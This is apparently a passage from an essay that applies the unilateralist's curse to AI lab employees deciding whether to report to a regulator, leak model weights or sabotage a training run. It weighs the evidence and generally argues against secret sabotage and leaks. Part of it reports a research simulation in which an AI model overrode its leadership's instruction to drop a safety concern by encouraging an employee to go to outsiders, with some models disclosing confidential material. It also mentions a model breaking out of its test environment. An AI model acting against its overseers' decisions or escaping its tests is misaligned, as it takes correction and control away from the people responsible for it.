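Deciding who should have a vote is harder. A decision that only three people can make may affect millions. Some people may be unable to act because they decided years ago that the project was a bad idea and never acquired the means. If they have no vote, the result will lean towards the enthusiasts. But outsiders may not know enough to judge, and in the HIV case the scientists couldn't inform them without revealing the secret. The 2013 paper suggests that the scientists could imagine how outsiders would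 vote if they knew the facts. It also asks whether someone who intends to go ahead whatever the result should have a vote, and it leaves these questions open.

People with different moral theories can accept such rules for different reasons. Rule consequentialists judge an act by whether it follows the rules that would have the best results if people generally accepted them, so they might treat conformity as a moral duty. Others might see it as a practical guide for people who want to do good and know they make mistakes.

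### Would rational people escape the curse?

The basic model assumes that people follow their own estimates and ignore what they could infer if their own choice were pivotal. In the LessWrong post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, Petersen shows that the model's conclusions depend heavily on this assumption.

Petersen returns to the scientists who must decide whether to publish. Publication is equally likely to be good or bad. Each scientist has a private impression that is right with probability p, which is more than one half, and the impressions are independent. All the scientists want the same outcome, and there are at least three of them. Suppose that they all simply follow their impressions. A scientist with a favourable impression is pivotal only if every other scientist has an unfavourable one. By Bayes' rule, the probability that publication is good is then

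P(good | pivotal, favourable impression) = 1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))<sup>N−2</sup>)

With ten scientists who are each right 75% of the time, this chance is about one in 6,600, so she should stay silent even though her own impression is favourable. A group of rational people would therefore not all follow their own impressions.

But her colleagues can reason in the same way. If all of them would stay silent whatever they thought, she learns nothing from their silence and should go back to trusting her impression. Petersen finds a stable solution in which each scientist with a favourable impression decides at random whether to publish. The probability of publishing is about 15% for fifteen scientists who are right 75% of the time and who want to publish whenever doing so is more likely to be good than bad.

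*Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2012) had already examined groups like this. If identical people with a common goal all use the same strategy, and no small change made by all of them together would improve it, then none of them can do better by changing strategy alone.

The group still performs badly under Petersen's solution. With his formula, a harmful paper appears about 43% of the time, compared with 99% if all fifteen scientists followed their impressions, but a beneficial paper now fails to appear about 18% of the time. Overall, the group chooses wrongly in roughly 30% of cases, compared with 25% if one scientist decided for everyone. In a very large group whose members want to be 70% sure before anyone publishes, harmful papers would appear about 12% of the time, but the group would fail to publish more than two thirds of the beneficial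 ones. Petersen calls such people "still rather lousy" at avoiding mistakes and recommends that they collaborate instead.

The result corrects a common belief that the curse threatens any group of well-meaning people, however they reason. It doesn't contradict Bostrom and colleagues, who made their claim only about people acting on their own unadjusted judgment and who proposed reasoning as if one's own decision were pivotal. But the result depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that the group's members share the same goals and starting probabilities, although Petersen thinks the main point survives some differences in those probabilities. It also assumes that their impressions are independent and equally reliable, and that each member can count on the others to reason in the same way. If a member suspects that her colleagues just follow their impressions, their silence is strong evidence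 against publishing.

The evidence on whether real people think like this is mixed. Petersen cites jury experiments in which individuals considered when their votes would matter, and a study of federal auctions in which firms bid very rationally. Holt and Sherman's bidders did not reason this way. A person who decides once in her life whether to leak something lacks the chance that firms that bid regularly have to learn from expensive mistakes.

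### Has acting alone mostly been good?

Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle. Many advances that people now admire began with mavericks and dissidents whose contemporaries opposed them. In the 2013 working paper, they worried that by their reasoning Galileo should have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped promoting the idea that the Earth goes round the Sun, which they found "embarrassing for our argumentation". The 2016 article leaves Galileo out but keeps Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret study that revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going. Most people with access to the study presumably thought a leak would do no good. If Ellsberg had decided by imagining a vote among them, he would apparently have had to keep quiet.

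Hornbein (2020), in *The unilateralist's "curse" is mostly good*, argues that people use the curse to justify conformity and discourage bold projects, even though individuals who defied established norms have brought about much of human progress. His examples include Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom, and Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged his colleagues to wash their hands. He accepts that some areas, such as weapons technology, call for particular caution, but argues that in most others the benefits of acting alone far outweigh the downsides.

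Some of these examples don't fit the model. Slaveholders opposed Tubman out of self-interest, not because their estimate of the common good differed slightly from hers. The 2013 paper raises a similar doubt about Galileo, since it isn't clear that many others could have done what he did or that everyone involved cared only about the common good. Semmelweis is a better example, because his colleagues presumably also wanted their patients to live. The record is a good reason not to defer to every majority or authority, but it is weaker evidence about groups whose members share a goal and differ only in their estimates.

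"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" offers several replies. People may remember the successes of unilateral action better than its failures, especially if the successes were rarer but more spectacular. In Ellsberg's case, an imaginary vote that included the American public might have approved the leak. This reply could justify Ellsberg's leak, but it makes the principle less definite, because a person who wants to act can look for an electorate that agrees with her.

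They also consider that humanity may have been lucky. Scientists who defied authority over the centuries may have been gambling that new knowledge would turn out well, and the good outcome doesn't show that the gamble was wise. Alternatively, earlier generations may have been so deferential that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independent action. If it was luck, people should adopt the principle now, but if people are still too deferential, more conformity could make matters worse.

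*Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (2017), a blog post, suggests that people's instinct to conform may be too strong when they are reasoning alone but about right when any of them could act for the whole group. If so, someone who deliberately adds a principle of conformity would be correcting the same error twice. But Bostrom and colleagues argue that modern science rewards originality and being first, so scientists may no longer have much bias against acting alone. That is a guess about one profession, and one would have to find out how much people defer to each other in a particular workplace.

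The 2013 paper also raises a concern about power, which is that conformity helps groups hold together, including groups that should fall apart. If any one boss in a criminal cartel can destroy it by leaving, the public is better off when each boss leaves as soon as he sees fit. The bosses may even believe that they serve the common good, and a principle of respecting the majority would help keep the cartel going.

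### When society already guards against the curse

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks it often matters less in practice than in theory. Institutions that developed to solve other problems can also restrain people who act alone. For example, a single city could perhaps afford to cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles, but Armstrong thinks it is very unlikely to try, because countries have learned to settle such matters through long, tedious negotiations in which they share information.

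Society sometimes benefits when individuals are too optimistic. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should almost certainly pass it on for further testing, which is designed to catch the dangers. Most entrepreneurs overrate their ideas and fail, but a market economy depends on people trying them. In both cases, other people can stop a bad project before it does much harm.

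Armstrong expects the curse to matter most where such safeguards are weak, and he names three such areas. The first is tail risks, which are unlikely but extremely harmful events. Institutions don't prepare for them because they happen so rarely, and people's estimates differ widely because there is little data. Larger errors in these estimates make the curse worse. In the earlier example, doubling the errors raises the chance that at least one of ten people takes the harmful act from 82% to more than 97%. The other two areas are under-regulated fields, such as leaded petrol in the 1920s, and new technologies that have no rules yet. Armstrong wrote in 2016 that future artificial intelligence would belong to all three, so people working on it should take extra care before acting on their own judgment.

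## Does the curse apply to an AI lab's employees?

The unilateralist's curse fits a leak of model weights closely, damage to a training run fairly well, and a report to a regulator poorly. The fit depends on how well the curse's assumptions match what an employee can do in each case.

### Testing the assumptions

The curse applies only when at least two people could each take the same action. In the engineer's case, two hundred people could damage the run. Fewer could probably leak the weights, because a lab has good reason to guard them more closely than its documents, and many more, including former employees, could write to a regulator. Outsiders sometimes belong in the count too. Until the late 1970s, only four governments are thought to have known how a hydrogen bomb works, and all of them kept it secret. Bostrom and colleagues recount that staff at the magazine *The Progressive* then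 worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

A lab could make it impossible for anyone to do something dangerous alone. But *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay about groups that campaign on behalf of AI systems, points out that a similar problem remains when any two people can act together. If ten people each have a 16% chance of wrongly favouring an act, the chance that at least two of them do is 49%, compared with 82% for at least one. Among two hundred people, at least two will almost certainly wrongly favour it, although they would have to find each other.

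The model also assumes that everyone wants the same outcome. Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger nearly fit this assumption. Both feared extinction, but Hubinger thought Anthropic was trying its best and Coxon did not, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Other employees may care more about their shares, their careers or a grudge. A comment under Hornbein's essay makes a similar point, that most of the officials who chose not to leak the Pentagon Papers had taken part in the conduct the papers revealed.

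The curse still applies when employees have mixed motives, but its effects are harder to predict. Money and loyalty push people towards silence. However, people tend to overrate their own ideas, and those who tolerate risk well are the most likely to act. An employee who leaks may therefore be unusually optimistic about leaking, unusually bold, or both.

Whether one act is enough depends on what it is meant to achieve. A report achieves little until an official follows it up. A leak also needs a journalist to publish it, but this is a weaker check because the leaker can approach several newspapers and needs only one to agree. A saboteur can ruin a training run and do all the harm of sabotage by herself, but she can bring about only a small part of the benefit she hopes for, because other runs and other labs will continue. In *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, a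 blogger guesses that removing an entire company would slow AI by less than 10%, and that AI might even speed up if the company's researchers moved to the leading project. Ruining one run would normally achieve less than removing the company that planned it.

The remaining assumptions concern whether the act can be reversed and whether it can be discussed beforehand. A regulator can close an inquiry that finds nothing, and a lab can usually repeat a ruined run if it has the time and money, but nobody can recall published weights. The engineer can discuss a report with a lawyer or a trusted colleague, but if she tells colleagues that she means to damage the run, they may feel bound to stop her. Keeping the plan secret deprives her of criticism that could catch a mistake. In an example from the essay on digital minds, ten organisations each misjudge a hard question 10% of the time, so the chance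 that none of them wrongly goes ahead is about 35%. If criticism from inside and outside reduces each one's error rate to 3%, that chance rises to about 74%. The engineer can still ask her colleagues whether the run is too dangerous, but she would risk revealing her plan by asking whether sabotage would help.

| Assumption | Report to a regulator | Leak of model weights | Damage to a training run |
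|---|---|---|---|
| Several people could do it | Yes: anyone with evidence | Probably, but fewer if the lab guards the weights well | Yes: two hundred in the engineer's case |
| They share a goal | Partly: careers and shares discourage reporting | Partly: some may simply favour open access to AI | Partly: some may have a grudge |
| Their errors are independent | Partly: they rely on the same internal tests | Partly: they all have to guess who would use the weights | Partly: they rely on the same internal tests |
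| One act is enough | No: officials decide what happens next | Yes: one copy is enough | Yes for this run, no for AI as a whole |
| Nobody can undo it | No: officials can drop the case | Yes | Partly: the lab can repeat the run but loses time and money |
| They can't consult one another | No: they can usually take advice | Mostly: talking would expose the plan | Mostly: talking would expose the plan |
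| **Strength of the curse** | **Weak** | **Very strong** | **Strong** |

Fewer people could leak weights, but even four are enough for a 50% chance that someone wrongly takes an act with a value of −1.

### When colleagues make the same mistake

If ten people all make exactly the same error, they behave like one person, and the chance that someone takes such an action falls from 82% to 16%. But the engineer then gains nothing by asking her colleagues, because they all make the same mistake she does.

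The table compares acting alone with pooling estimates, where all ten people average their judgments and act only if the average is above zero. In the middle row, half the variance in each person's error comes from a source all ten share.

| How much of the error is shared | Chance that at least one of ten acts wrongly | Chance that the ten act wrongly after pooling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | less than 0.1% |
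| Half | 54% | 9% |
| All | 16% | 16% |

When people share half of their error, at least one of them is still more likely than not to act wrongly alone, and consultation helps much less than it would if their errors were independent. Adding more people barely improves the pooled judgment, which would be wrong about 8% of the time even with thousands of colleagues.

Shared errors also make a group more likely to miss something worth doing. If an act has a value of +1 and the errors are independent, ten people will almost never all reject it. If they all make the same error, they will all reject it 16% of the time, and adding more people who share the error doesn't change that.

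Lab employees can make the same mistake for several reasons. They study similar subjects, read the same papers and rely on the same internal tests, so a test that misses a dangerous behaviour misleads everyone who trusts it. People who think it is wrong to build the lab's AI systems mostly either don't apply or leave, so the staff as a whole may be too confident that the work is acceptable. Safety researchers may share a different bias. Some learned the arguments about extinction in the effective altruism or rationalist communities, where they still have many friends, so if one of those arguments is flawed, they and their friends may all overestimate the danger.

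Armstrong describes something similar among scientists who made flu viruses more dangerous to study them. When critics challenged the work, the researchers cited internal reviews and reviews by people with priorities close to their own. More reviewers of this kind would have done little to correct a mistake they all shared.

In another comment on Hornbein's essay, 90% of a hypothetical population get their opinion on some topic from a single guru. Anyone who agrees with the guru seems to have a huge majority behind them, but that majority is repeating one person's opinion. The commenter recommends a lesson from the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock that agreement means more when it comes from people who usually disagree. The engineer would learn more from a colleague outside the safety team who had independently become worried than from five friends who had read the same essay.

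A long list of signatures is hard to interpret for the same reason. The chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta signed the July 2026 letter about pacing AI development, as did five of Anthropic's seven co-founders. The blogger who wrote about the Hugging Face incident thought their signatures showed everyone at these companies that their executives approved of a slowdown. An employee who signs after her bosses do adds less independent evidence than the first person to speak up.

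None of this establishes how similar lab employees' errors are. Employees disagree in public often enough to rule out a single shared error, but they have too much in common for their errors to plausibly be completely independent. A majority vote can still work well with some correlation, as Bostrom and colleagues note in their 2013 paper. The engineer has good reason to consult her colleagues, but she should give more weight to how many separate reasons they offer than to how many people offer them.

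### Is the lab itself the unilateralist?

A defender of the engineer can argue that the curse applies to her employer too. A handful of companies could each build a dangerous model, and the one most confident that it is safe may build it first, making the decision for everyone. If five labs judge a model independently and its true value is −1, there is about a 58% chance that at least one builds it. It seems odd to ask the engineer to defer to others when her employer has not done so.

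Armstrong similarly argued in 2016 that large technology companies should take the curse into account and not trust their first judgment, because they can give a product to so many people at once that governments will struggle to withdraw it if it is popular but harmful. Some lab leaders now seem to accept part of this. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Axios found that executives and researchers were asking governments, rivals and other institutions to impose restraint because they did not think they could safely slow down alone.

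The labs' problem is not obviously the unilateralist's curse, but a comment on *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, a 2025 essay against treating AGI as inevitable, makes that charge more plausible. The commenter argued that AI companies are not in a tragedy of the commons, where each one gains by leaving the damage to others, because an extinction would kill their founders, investors and engineers too. On this view, the companies mainly disagree about the likelihood of a disaster and the value of faster economic growth. That fits the curse, which affects people who share a danger but disagree about its size.

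The commenter probably overstates how much the labs' interests overlap. The leading company gains money and influence that its rivals lose, and each company may feel that it adds only a little to a danger the others would create anyway. They could then all agree that the race is harmful and keep racing. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the same argument about countries when he said that America can't pause because China won't. Better estimates would help if the labs were mistaken about the danger, but a company that understands the danger and fears its rivals needs assurance that they will stop too.

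Even if the lab is a unilateralist, that alone doesn't justify the engineer in wrecking the run. There is some case for wrecking it, since she would be stopping a gamble with other people's lives, and the lab can try again after a mistaken stoppage, whereas nobody recovers from extinction. But this argument depends on her predicting correctly what happens next. If rivals carry on and the lab repeats the run with fewer safety staff, she has delayed the gamble and perhaps made it worse. The argument doesn't support leaking the weights at all, because a leak would let many more people act on their own optimism.

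The curse also applies to her as a spoiler. If all two hundred people with access would wreck any run they judged harmful, at least one would almost certainly wreck a given run, whether its value was −1 or +1. Two hundred separate vetoes would therefore not be a useful check on the lab, because a useful check has to stop bad runs more often than good ones, and these vetoes would stop nearly all of both.

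The charge against the labs is a much better argument for giving an outside decision-maker authority over all of them. Bostrom and colleagues (2013) suggest that people may have a moral reason to promote institutions that make situations where the curse arises rarer, especially in matters of global importance. A national regulator would solve only part of the problem, because if every company obeys its own country's laws, the country with the most favourable view of a project is the most likely to allow it.

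The engineer might reply that the labs themselves obstruct the creation of such an authority. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, told his followers that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. Armstrong thinks that where regulation has a known flaw, companies and the people who design their products have to take responsibility. That is a good reason for an engineer to refuse to build something, but it doesn't show that she may secretly overrule everyone else.

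The argument does weaken the lab's claim on her obedience, because her managers can't present their decision to train the model as the considered judgment of everyone it puts at risk, but the same is true of her own decision.

### Whose judgment counts?

Under the principle of conformity, the engineer should give weight to what the group would decide, and she can reach opposite conclusions depending on which group she has in mind.

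- **Her team.** If she works with a dozen safety researchers who think the run is reckless, imagining a vote among them may encourage her to act. They understand the evidence, but they may also share her mistakes.
- **The lab's staff.** Most of the two hundred people with access have kept working, so a vote among them would probably tell her to hold back. They know a lot about the project, and many of them would lose money if it stopped.
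- **Employees of all labs.** The July letter shows considerable support for pacing the whole industry. That is not support for stopping one company, which some people at rival labs might welcome for commercial reasons.
- **The public.** Everyone would suffer in a catastrophe, which gives them a strong claim to a say, but the engineer would have to guess what they would think if they had seen the evidence.

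To avoid picking a group just because it agrees with her, an employee can choose the group before guessing how it would vote. She can also give a reason for the choice that she would accept from a colleague who wanted to leak something she thought should stay secret.

A single vote combines two separate questions, how dangerous the run is and who may expose the world to that danger. To answer the first, she should consult people who understand the evidence and are unlikely to share her errors, wherever they work. Expertise matters less for the second, and the people who would bear the risk have a claim to be heard. A small group of experts can judge the danger well without having any right to decide who may impose it.

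The wording of the vote also matters. A majority of the public might want the lab to stop the run but not want one employee to stop it in secret, because they would not trust the next employee who claimed to be acting for them.

Whether the engineer should defer to her managers is a separate question. Bostrom and colleagues compare their principle to the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority. Roughly, Raz holds that a person should accept someone's authority if following their directions is more likely to lead her to do what she has good reason to do than relying on her own judgment. Managers probably meet this test on most questions about running a company. Their case is weaker when the question is whether to give up a lead over a rival for the sake of safety, because commercial pressure is most likely to distort their judgment there. A regulator without shares in the company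 might judge that question better than either the managers or the engineer.

### The cost of holding back

Restraint also harms people, but the harm is harder to notice than that of a reckless leak, which has a date and a culprit. If a hundred people see a warning sign and each decides that it isn't their place to say anything, there may be no record that anyone could have spoken up.

The basic model makes this kind of failure look rare because it assumes that people act whenever their estimate is above zero. Real employees face much stronger pressure to do nothing. Hornbein lists the instinct to conform, loyalty to friends, lawsuits, lost promotions and the difficulty of finding something better to do. Suppose these pressures already stop each of ten employees from acting unless their estimate is above 3. If an act has a value of +1, the chance that at least one of them acts is only about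 21%. If each of them then learns about the curse and raises that threshold by 1.6, the margin that suits ten people who don't face these pressures, the chance falls to about 0.2%. The extra caution prevents almost no harm, because a group with a threshold of 3 would hardly ever have taken an act with a value of −1.

A lab with two hundred such employees would fare better, since one of them would probably still act if their errors were independent. But they might all fear the same thing, such as losing their shares, in which case a larger group would help less. People who invoke the curse to discourage an employee should therefore first ask how much already discourages her, which depends on the action. An employee who would never think of damaging a training run may also be afraid to send a regulator a test result.

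The harm from each mistake matters as well as how often it happens. If overlooking a real danger would be a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary inquiry, the engineer should report her evidence even when she thinks there is only about a 1% chance that it points to a real danger officials could still prevent. This policy would be worth following even though many of her reports would be false alarms. She can't reason this way about leaking weights, because a mistaken leak could itself contribute to the catastrophe she wants to prevent.

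## Does inside knowledge justify acting alone?

In their basic model of the unilateralist's curse, Bostrom and colleagues draw each person's error from the same distribution, so nobody has a special reason to trust her own estimate over anyone else's. The engineer can object that she has read the results from the AI model that broke out of its test environment, while the public and the regulators may not even know that the tests took place. If she defers to how she imagines they would vote, she lets people who haven't seen the results overrule someone who has.

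This objection is especially strong at AI labs. Mills's sources say that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sell. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that many potentially catastrophic risks could emerge long before a release, when hardly anyone except staff can notice them. LawAI, a research institute, notes more generally that employees often witness wrongdoing well before the public or the government learns of it.

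The mathematics also partly supports the insider. The best way to pool independent estimates is to weight each person's estimate in inverse proportion to the square of their typical error. Someone whose errors are half as large as other people's therefore counts as much as four of them, and someone whose errors are a tenth as large counts as much as a hundred, whereas a simple vote counts everyone equally.

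But two hundred of her colleagues have the same access. Suppose everyone with access makes errors half as large as those in the earlier examples. If an act has a value of −1, one person deciding alone will wrongly take it about 2% of the time instead of 16%. The chance that at least one person takes it is 21% among ten of them and 99% among two hundred. The engineer's knowledge is a good reason to trust her over the public, but not over colleagues who know as much as she does, and the curse can arise among them alone.

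### Facts, skill and judgment

An insider may know facts that other people haven't seen, be more skilled at interpreting them, or judge probabilities and values differently. The engineer could claim all three. She has the test results. She may have learned from years of similar tests which failures tend to get worse in larger models, something an official reading the same results would miss. She may also think that staying ahead of a rival doesn't justify even a 1% risk of catastrophe, while her manager thinks it does. That last difference is a doubtful advantage, since he can also claim that his judgment is better.

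Disclosure can pass on only the facts. A regulator who receives the test results has seen the same evidence as the insider. The insider can explain how she interprets it, and a third-party evaluator can check her reasoning, but nobody acquires her experience by reading a document. She can also argue for her values, though the regulator may understand them and still reject them.

If her case rests on facts, she has a much better reason to reveal them than to wreck the run. People with authority can then decide with the evidence in front of them. If she secretly wrecks the run, they still won't have that evidence, and they may restart the run with the same false confidence.

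She can find out what her case rests on by imagining that everyone concerned has read the results. If she thinks they would then agree with her, she should try to show them the results. If she expects many to disagree anyway, her case rests on her own skill or judgment, and she can't dismiss them as uninformed. Her managers and most of her colleagues have read the results and kept working. People often disagree even after a thorough briefing, especially about rare disasters, where, as Armstrong notes, conclusions depend heavily on the theoretical model a person uses.

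Disclosing some facts publicly would be dangerous, and executives fear, according to Transformer, that staff could release trade secrets and call it whistleblowing. Both risks are smaller if she goes to someone who can examine confidential material without publishing it, where the law provides such a channel. Ellsberg argues in *Secrecy and National Security Whistleblowing* that a whistleblower also usually needs documents to be believed, because the press and the public tend to give official accounts the benefit of the doubt. He adds that colleagues regard handing over documents as the ultimate betrayal.

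An official who reads the evidence and does nothing may be making a terrible mistake. But he is now informed, so the engineer would need an argument other than inside knowledge for overruling him.

### What does colleagues' silence show?

Two hundred people have read the evidence and hardly anyone has objected, which seems odd if it is so alarming. Those who stayed silent may have found the results less worrying than the engineer did, or they may be just as worried but afraid to say so.

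Suppose she starts by thinking there is a 50% chance that action is warranted. Ten colleagues have seen similar evidence. If action is warranted, each of them is convinced of it with probability 0.8, and if it isn't, with probability 0.2. Convinced colleagues speak up with probability s, and the others stay silent. A given colleague then stays silent with probability 1 − 0.8s if action is warranted and 1 − 0.2s if it isn't. If all ten are silent, Bayes' rule gives

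P(warranted | ten silent) = (1 − 0.8s)<sup>10</sup> / [(1 − 0.8s)<sup>10</sup> + (1 − 0.2s)<sup>10</sup>]

The answer depends almost entirely on how freely people speak. The table also shows what she should think if one of the ten speaks up.

| Chance that a convinced colleague speaks up | Her estimate if all ten are silent | Her estimate if one speaks and nine are silent |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 42% | 75% |
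| 30% | 11% | 37% |
| 60% | 0.5% | 3% |
| 90% | 0.002% | 0.03% |

If an employee's colleagues can speak freely, the silence of ten of them almost proves her wrong, and one who speaks up hardly changes that. If they are afraid to speak, their silence is only weak evidence against her, and she should give much more weight to one who does speak up.

With two hundred silent colleagues, even a 5% chance of each speaking up would lower her estimate to 0.2%, if they form their views and decide whether to speak independently. They may not do so independently, because something that frightens one of them probably frightens the rest. If she thinks there is an even chance that fear has silenced all of them, their silence lowers her estimate only to about 47%. The possibility of a shared fear limits what she can learn from silence, however many people are silent.

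Fear of retaliation therefore discourages individual whistleblowers and also deprives anyone considering acting alone of evidence they badly need. An employee who has misjudged a danger might learn of her mistake from her colleagues' silence, but only if they could have objected safely. A lab that frightens its staff also can't cite their silence as a sign that its work is safe.

### How freely do people speak?

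Several sources suggest that the true rate is well below 90%, though none of them measures it. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a study that found AI workers keeping quiet about safety concerns in meetings because they feared for their reputations. *Call on AI Companies: Publish Your Whistleblowing Policies*, an appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws on interviews with current and former insiders at frontier labs, many of whom didn't know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. One expected "subtle, indirect consequences" for using it, rather than dismissal. Another felt uncomfortable even asking how it worked, which suggests that it can take very little to keep someone quiet, though people who agreed to such interviews may be unusually distrustful.

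The dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026 may have lowered the rate further. Jasmine Wang said the message to remaining staff was that they could be next if they raised concerns, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Staff who believe her will keep quiet even if, as OpenAI says, the dismissals had nothing to do with raising concerns.

Older cases from other industries show what AI lab staff might fear. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, randomly sampled cases from 1978 to 2020 from public lists of notable whistleblowers. Employers or others retaliated against 57% to 67% of the whistleblowers (the range reflects missing information), and the careers of 43% to 57% suffered. Fear of retaliation had weighed against reporting in at least 43% of cases, and doubt that anyone would act on the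 report in at least 40%. All these people reported anyway, so the figures may well understate how much these worries affect people who never report. The sample is small and consists of well-known cases, in which retaliation may have been unusually common.

Ellsberg thinks careers explain only part of the silence. In his experience, officials come to see their promise of secrecy as part of who they are, because a prestigious group has trusted them, and they fear exile from that group more than punishment. For at least fifteen years after his trial ended in 1973, all but two or three of his former colleagues from the government and RAND, the research institute where he had worked, avoided being seen in the same room as him. He lists the tobacco industry, Enron and the Catholic Church's concealment of child abuse as cases where many insiders knew and almost none told outsiders for years. But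 all his examples are scandals that eventually became public, and he has no comparable list of times when insiders stayed silent because nothing was wrong.

Employees may speak more freely in private than in public. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a former colleague wrote in a staff group chat, "It's what we've all been saying". Researchers at several labs were discussing their fears in encrypted chats and at private dinners. An employee who hears only what people say in meetings could badly underestimate how many of them agree with her.

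She should still be careful about what she takes them to agree on. The employees in these accounts mostly thought that companies were developing AI too fast, and some were urging their executives to pause. That is evidence about the danger, but she can infer little from it about whether they think a leak would help, and even less about whether they think sabotage would, since worried colleagues may have considered sabotage and rejected it.

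None of these calculations applies to a fact that only she has seen. Her colleagues' silence isn't evidence of anything, because they have had no chance to react to that fact. The curse doesn't arise from it either, since nobody else can act on it. She has the most reason to trust her own judgment over theirs in this situation, but she could also change the most minds by simply telling them what she knows.

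### Seeing only part of the evidence

Labs don't show everything to everyone. The engineer has seen the test results, but she may not know about a fix that another team is preparing, or what her managers have told the government. Ellsberg describes lying even to his friend Tony Russo, who also worked at RAND and had a top secret clearance. Russo asked him several times about the study that became the Pentagon Papers. Ellsberg had it in his office safe, but Russo wasn't authorised to know.

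An employee who sees only part of a lab's evidence can be misled even if that part is accurate. Suppose a lab runs a hundred independent tests on a safe model, and each has a 2% chance of raising a false alarm. There is an 87% chance that at least one test raises an alarm, and an employee who sees only that test will think the model is dangerous. She could also mistake a dangerous model for a safe one if she sees only the tests it passes.

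At least 90% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample understood the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing, which suggests that insiders often do see enough. But these whistleblowers' reports had succeeded, and many concerned something already going on, such as fraud. The engineer is predicting what a model will do before it exists, and she could be wrong even if she knew everything about the previous model.

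An AI system may also choose which pieces of evidence an employee sees. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations in which models worked as assistants in fictional workplaces. In one, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 found evidence that a fictional version of Anthropic was about to overstate a safety result. The researchers had designed the scenario so that the concern was legitimate. The company's leaders reviewed it and told the model to drop the matter, but the model later gave evidence and encouragement to a hesitant employee, who raised the issue with outsiders. No model disclosed confidential material to outsiders itself in more than 3 of its 20 runs. The researchers were deliberately looking for failures, so these results don't show how often anything similar would happen in a real company. Maury Shenk, who runs an AI alignment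 company, made a similar criticism in The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘This is AI out of control’* (2026), saying that people can set up such scenarios to produce a particular outcome. Aengus Lynch, the lead researcher, told the Bureau that much of the information that moved the employee came from the AI, so it was hard to claim that she had "all the agency". A real employee in her position should check the original records and look for evidence that the model left out. She should also give less weight to agreement from colleagues who consulted the same model, since they may all be repeating its mistake.

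### Ellsberg's warning to Kissinger

Access to secrets can also make people overconfident. In late 1968, Ellsberg was advising Henry Kissinger, who was about to enter the government and receive clearances higher than top secret. *Daniel Ellsberg on the Limits of Knowledge* (Mother Jones, 2010) reprints Ellsberg's account, from his memoir *Secrets*, of what he told Kissinger.

Ellsberg said Kissinger would first be exhilarated, and then spend about two weeks feeling like a fool for having written about these subjects without knowing the secret information. After that, he would think everyone without the clearances was a fool. He would need two or three years to learn that the secret information was often inaccurate and left a great deal out. In the meantime, whenever an outsider gave him advice, he would wonder whether the person would say the same thing if they knew what he knew. Eventually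 he would find this so exhausting that he would stop listening, and he would become "incapable of learning from most people in the world". Ellsberg said he had seen this happen to his superiors, his colleagues and himself.

The story rests on Ellsberg's own account, and *Who Will Tell the People?*, The Nation's review of his memoir, questions how well he understood his relations with other people. But he was describing a failing he recognised in himself, and he had no obvious reason to invent it.

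His warning applies equally to the engineer's managers, who may also dismiss critics who haven't seen the unreleased models. Both she and they can guard against this by naming the specific fact that would change an outsider's mind. If the engineer can't say what a sceptical scientist has overlooked, his lack of access isn't a good reason to discount his argument.

### The most alarmed person in the room

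The curse also implies that an employee who acts is probably among the most alarmed of those who have seen the evidence. If two hundred people estimate the danger with independent errors, the highest estimate will on average be about 2.7 standard deviations too high. The engineer can't be sure that her estimate is the highest, but it is probably near the top if she is about to do something drastic that none of the others has done.

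Strong emotions can add to the error. Beri and Baker had the impression that whistleblowers were often highly distressed, and they think this probably affected the whistleblowers' decisions. At least a third of their sample seemed to be motivated partly by a grudge and at least 87% seemed to have moral motives, so the two often went together. Distress doesn't show that a person is wrong, since someone who has correctly recognised a serious danger has good reason to be upset.

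Famous whistleblowers are a poor guide to how often insiders are right. The US Securities and Exchange Commission received about 25,000 tips in the 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 whistleblowers. Some useful tips earn no award, and many tips come from people with no inside knowledge. But Beri and Baker note that whistleblower offices sift through tens of thousands of unhelpful tips every year.

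These offices can cope with so many mistaken reports because officials examine tips before acting on them. If the engineer sends her evidence to a regulator, the regulator can ask the lab for the results she didn't see and get a second opinion on the ones she did. If she wrecks the run instead, nobody can correct any mistake she has made until the damage is done.

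## Are whistleblowing, leaking and sabotage morally different?

The engineer's options differ morally in who receives the information or bears the harm, whether other people still make the final decision, whether anyone can reverse the act, whether it requires deceit, and whether anyone can hold her to account.

| | Report to a regulator | Leak to the press | Work slowdown | Destroying work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
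| Who receives the information or bears the harm? | Officials, who can keep it confidential | Every reader, including rival labs | The employer, and colleagues who rely on her | The employer, and colleagues who lose their work |
| Do others keep the final decision? | Yes | Mostly, though under public pressure | Partly: one slow worker rarely decides anything | No, until the lab can restart |
| Can anyone reverse it? | Mostly: officials can drop the case | No: readers can't forget a secret | Partly: the lab can't recover the time | Partly: the lab can repeat the work at a cost |
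| Does it need deceit? | No, though she may not tell her managers | Usually: she hides the contact and may have to lie | Yes, every day | Yes, at least until the damage is done |
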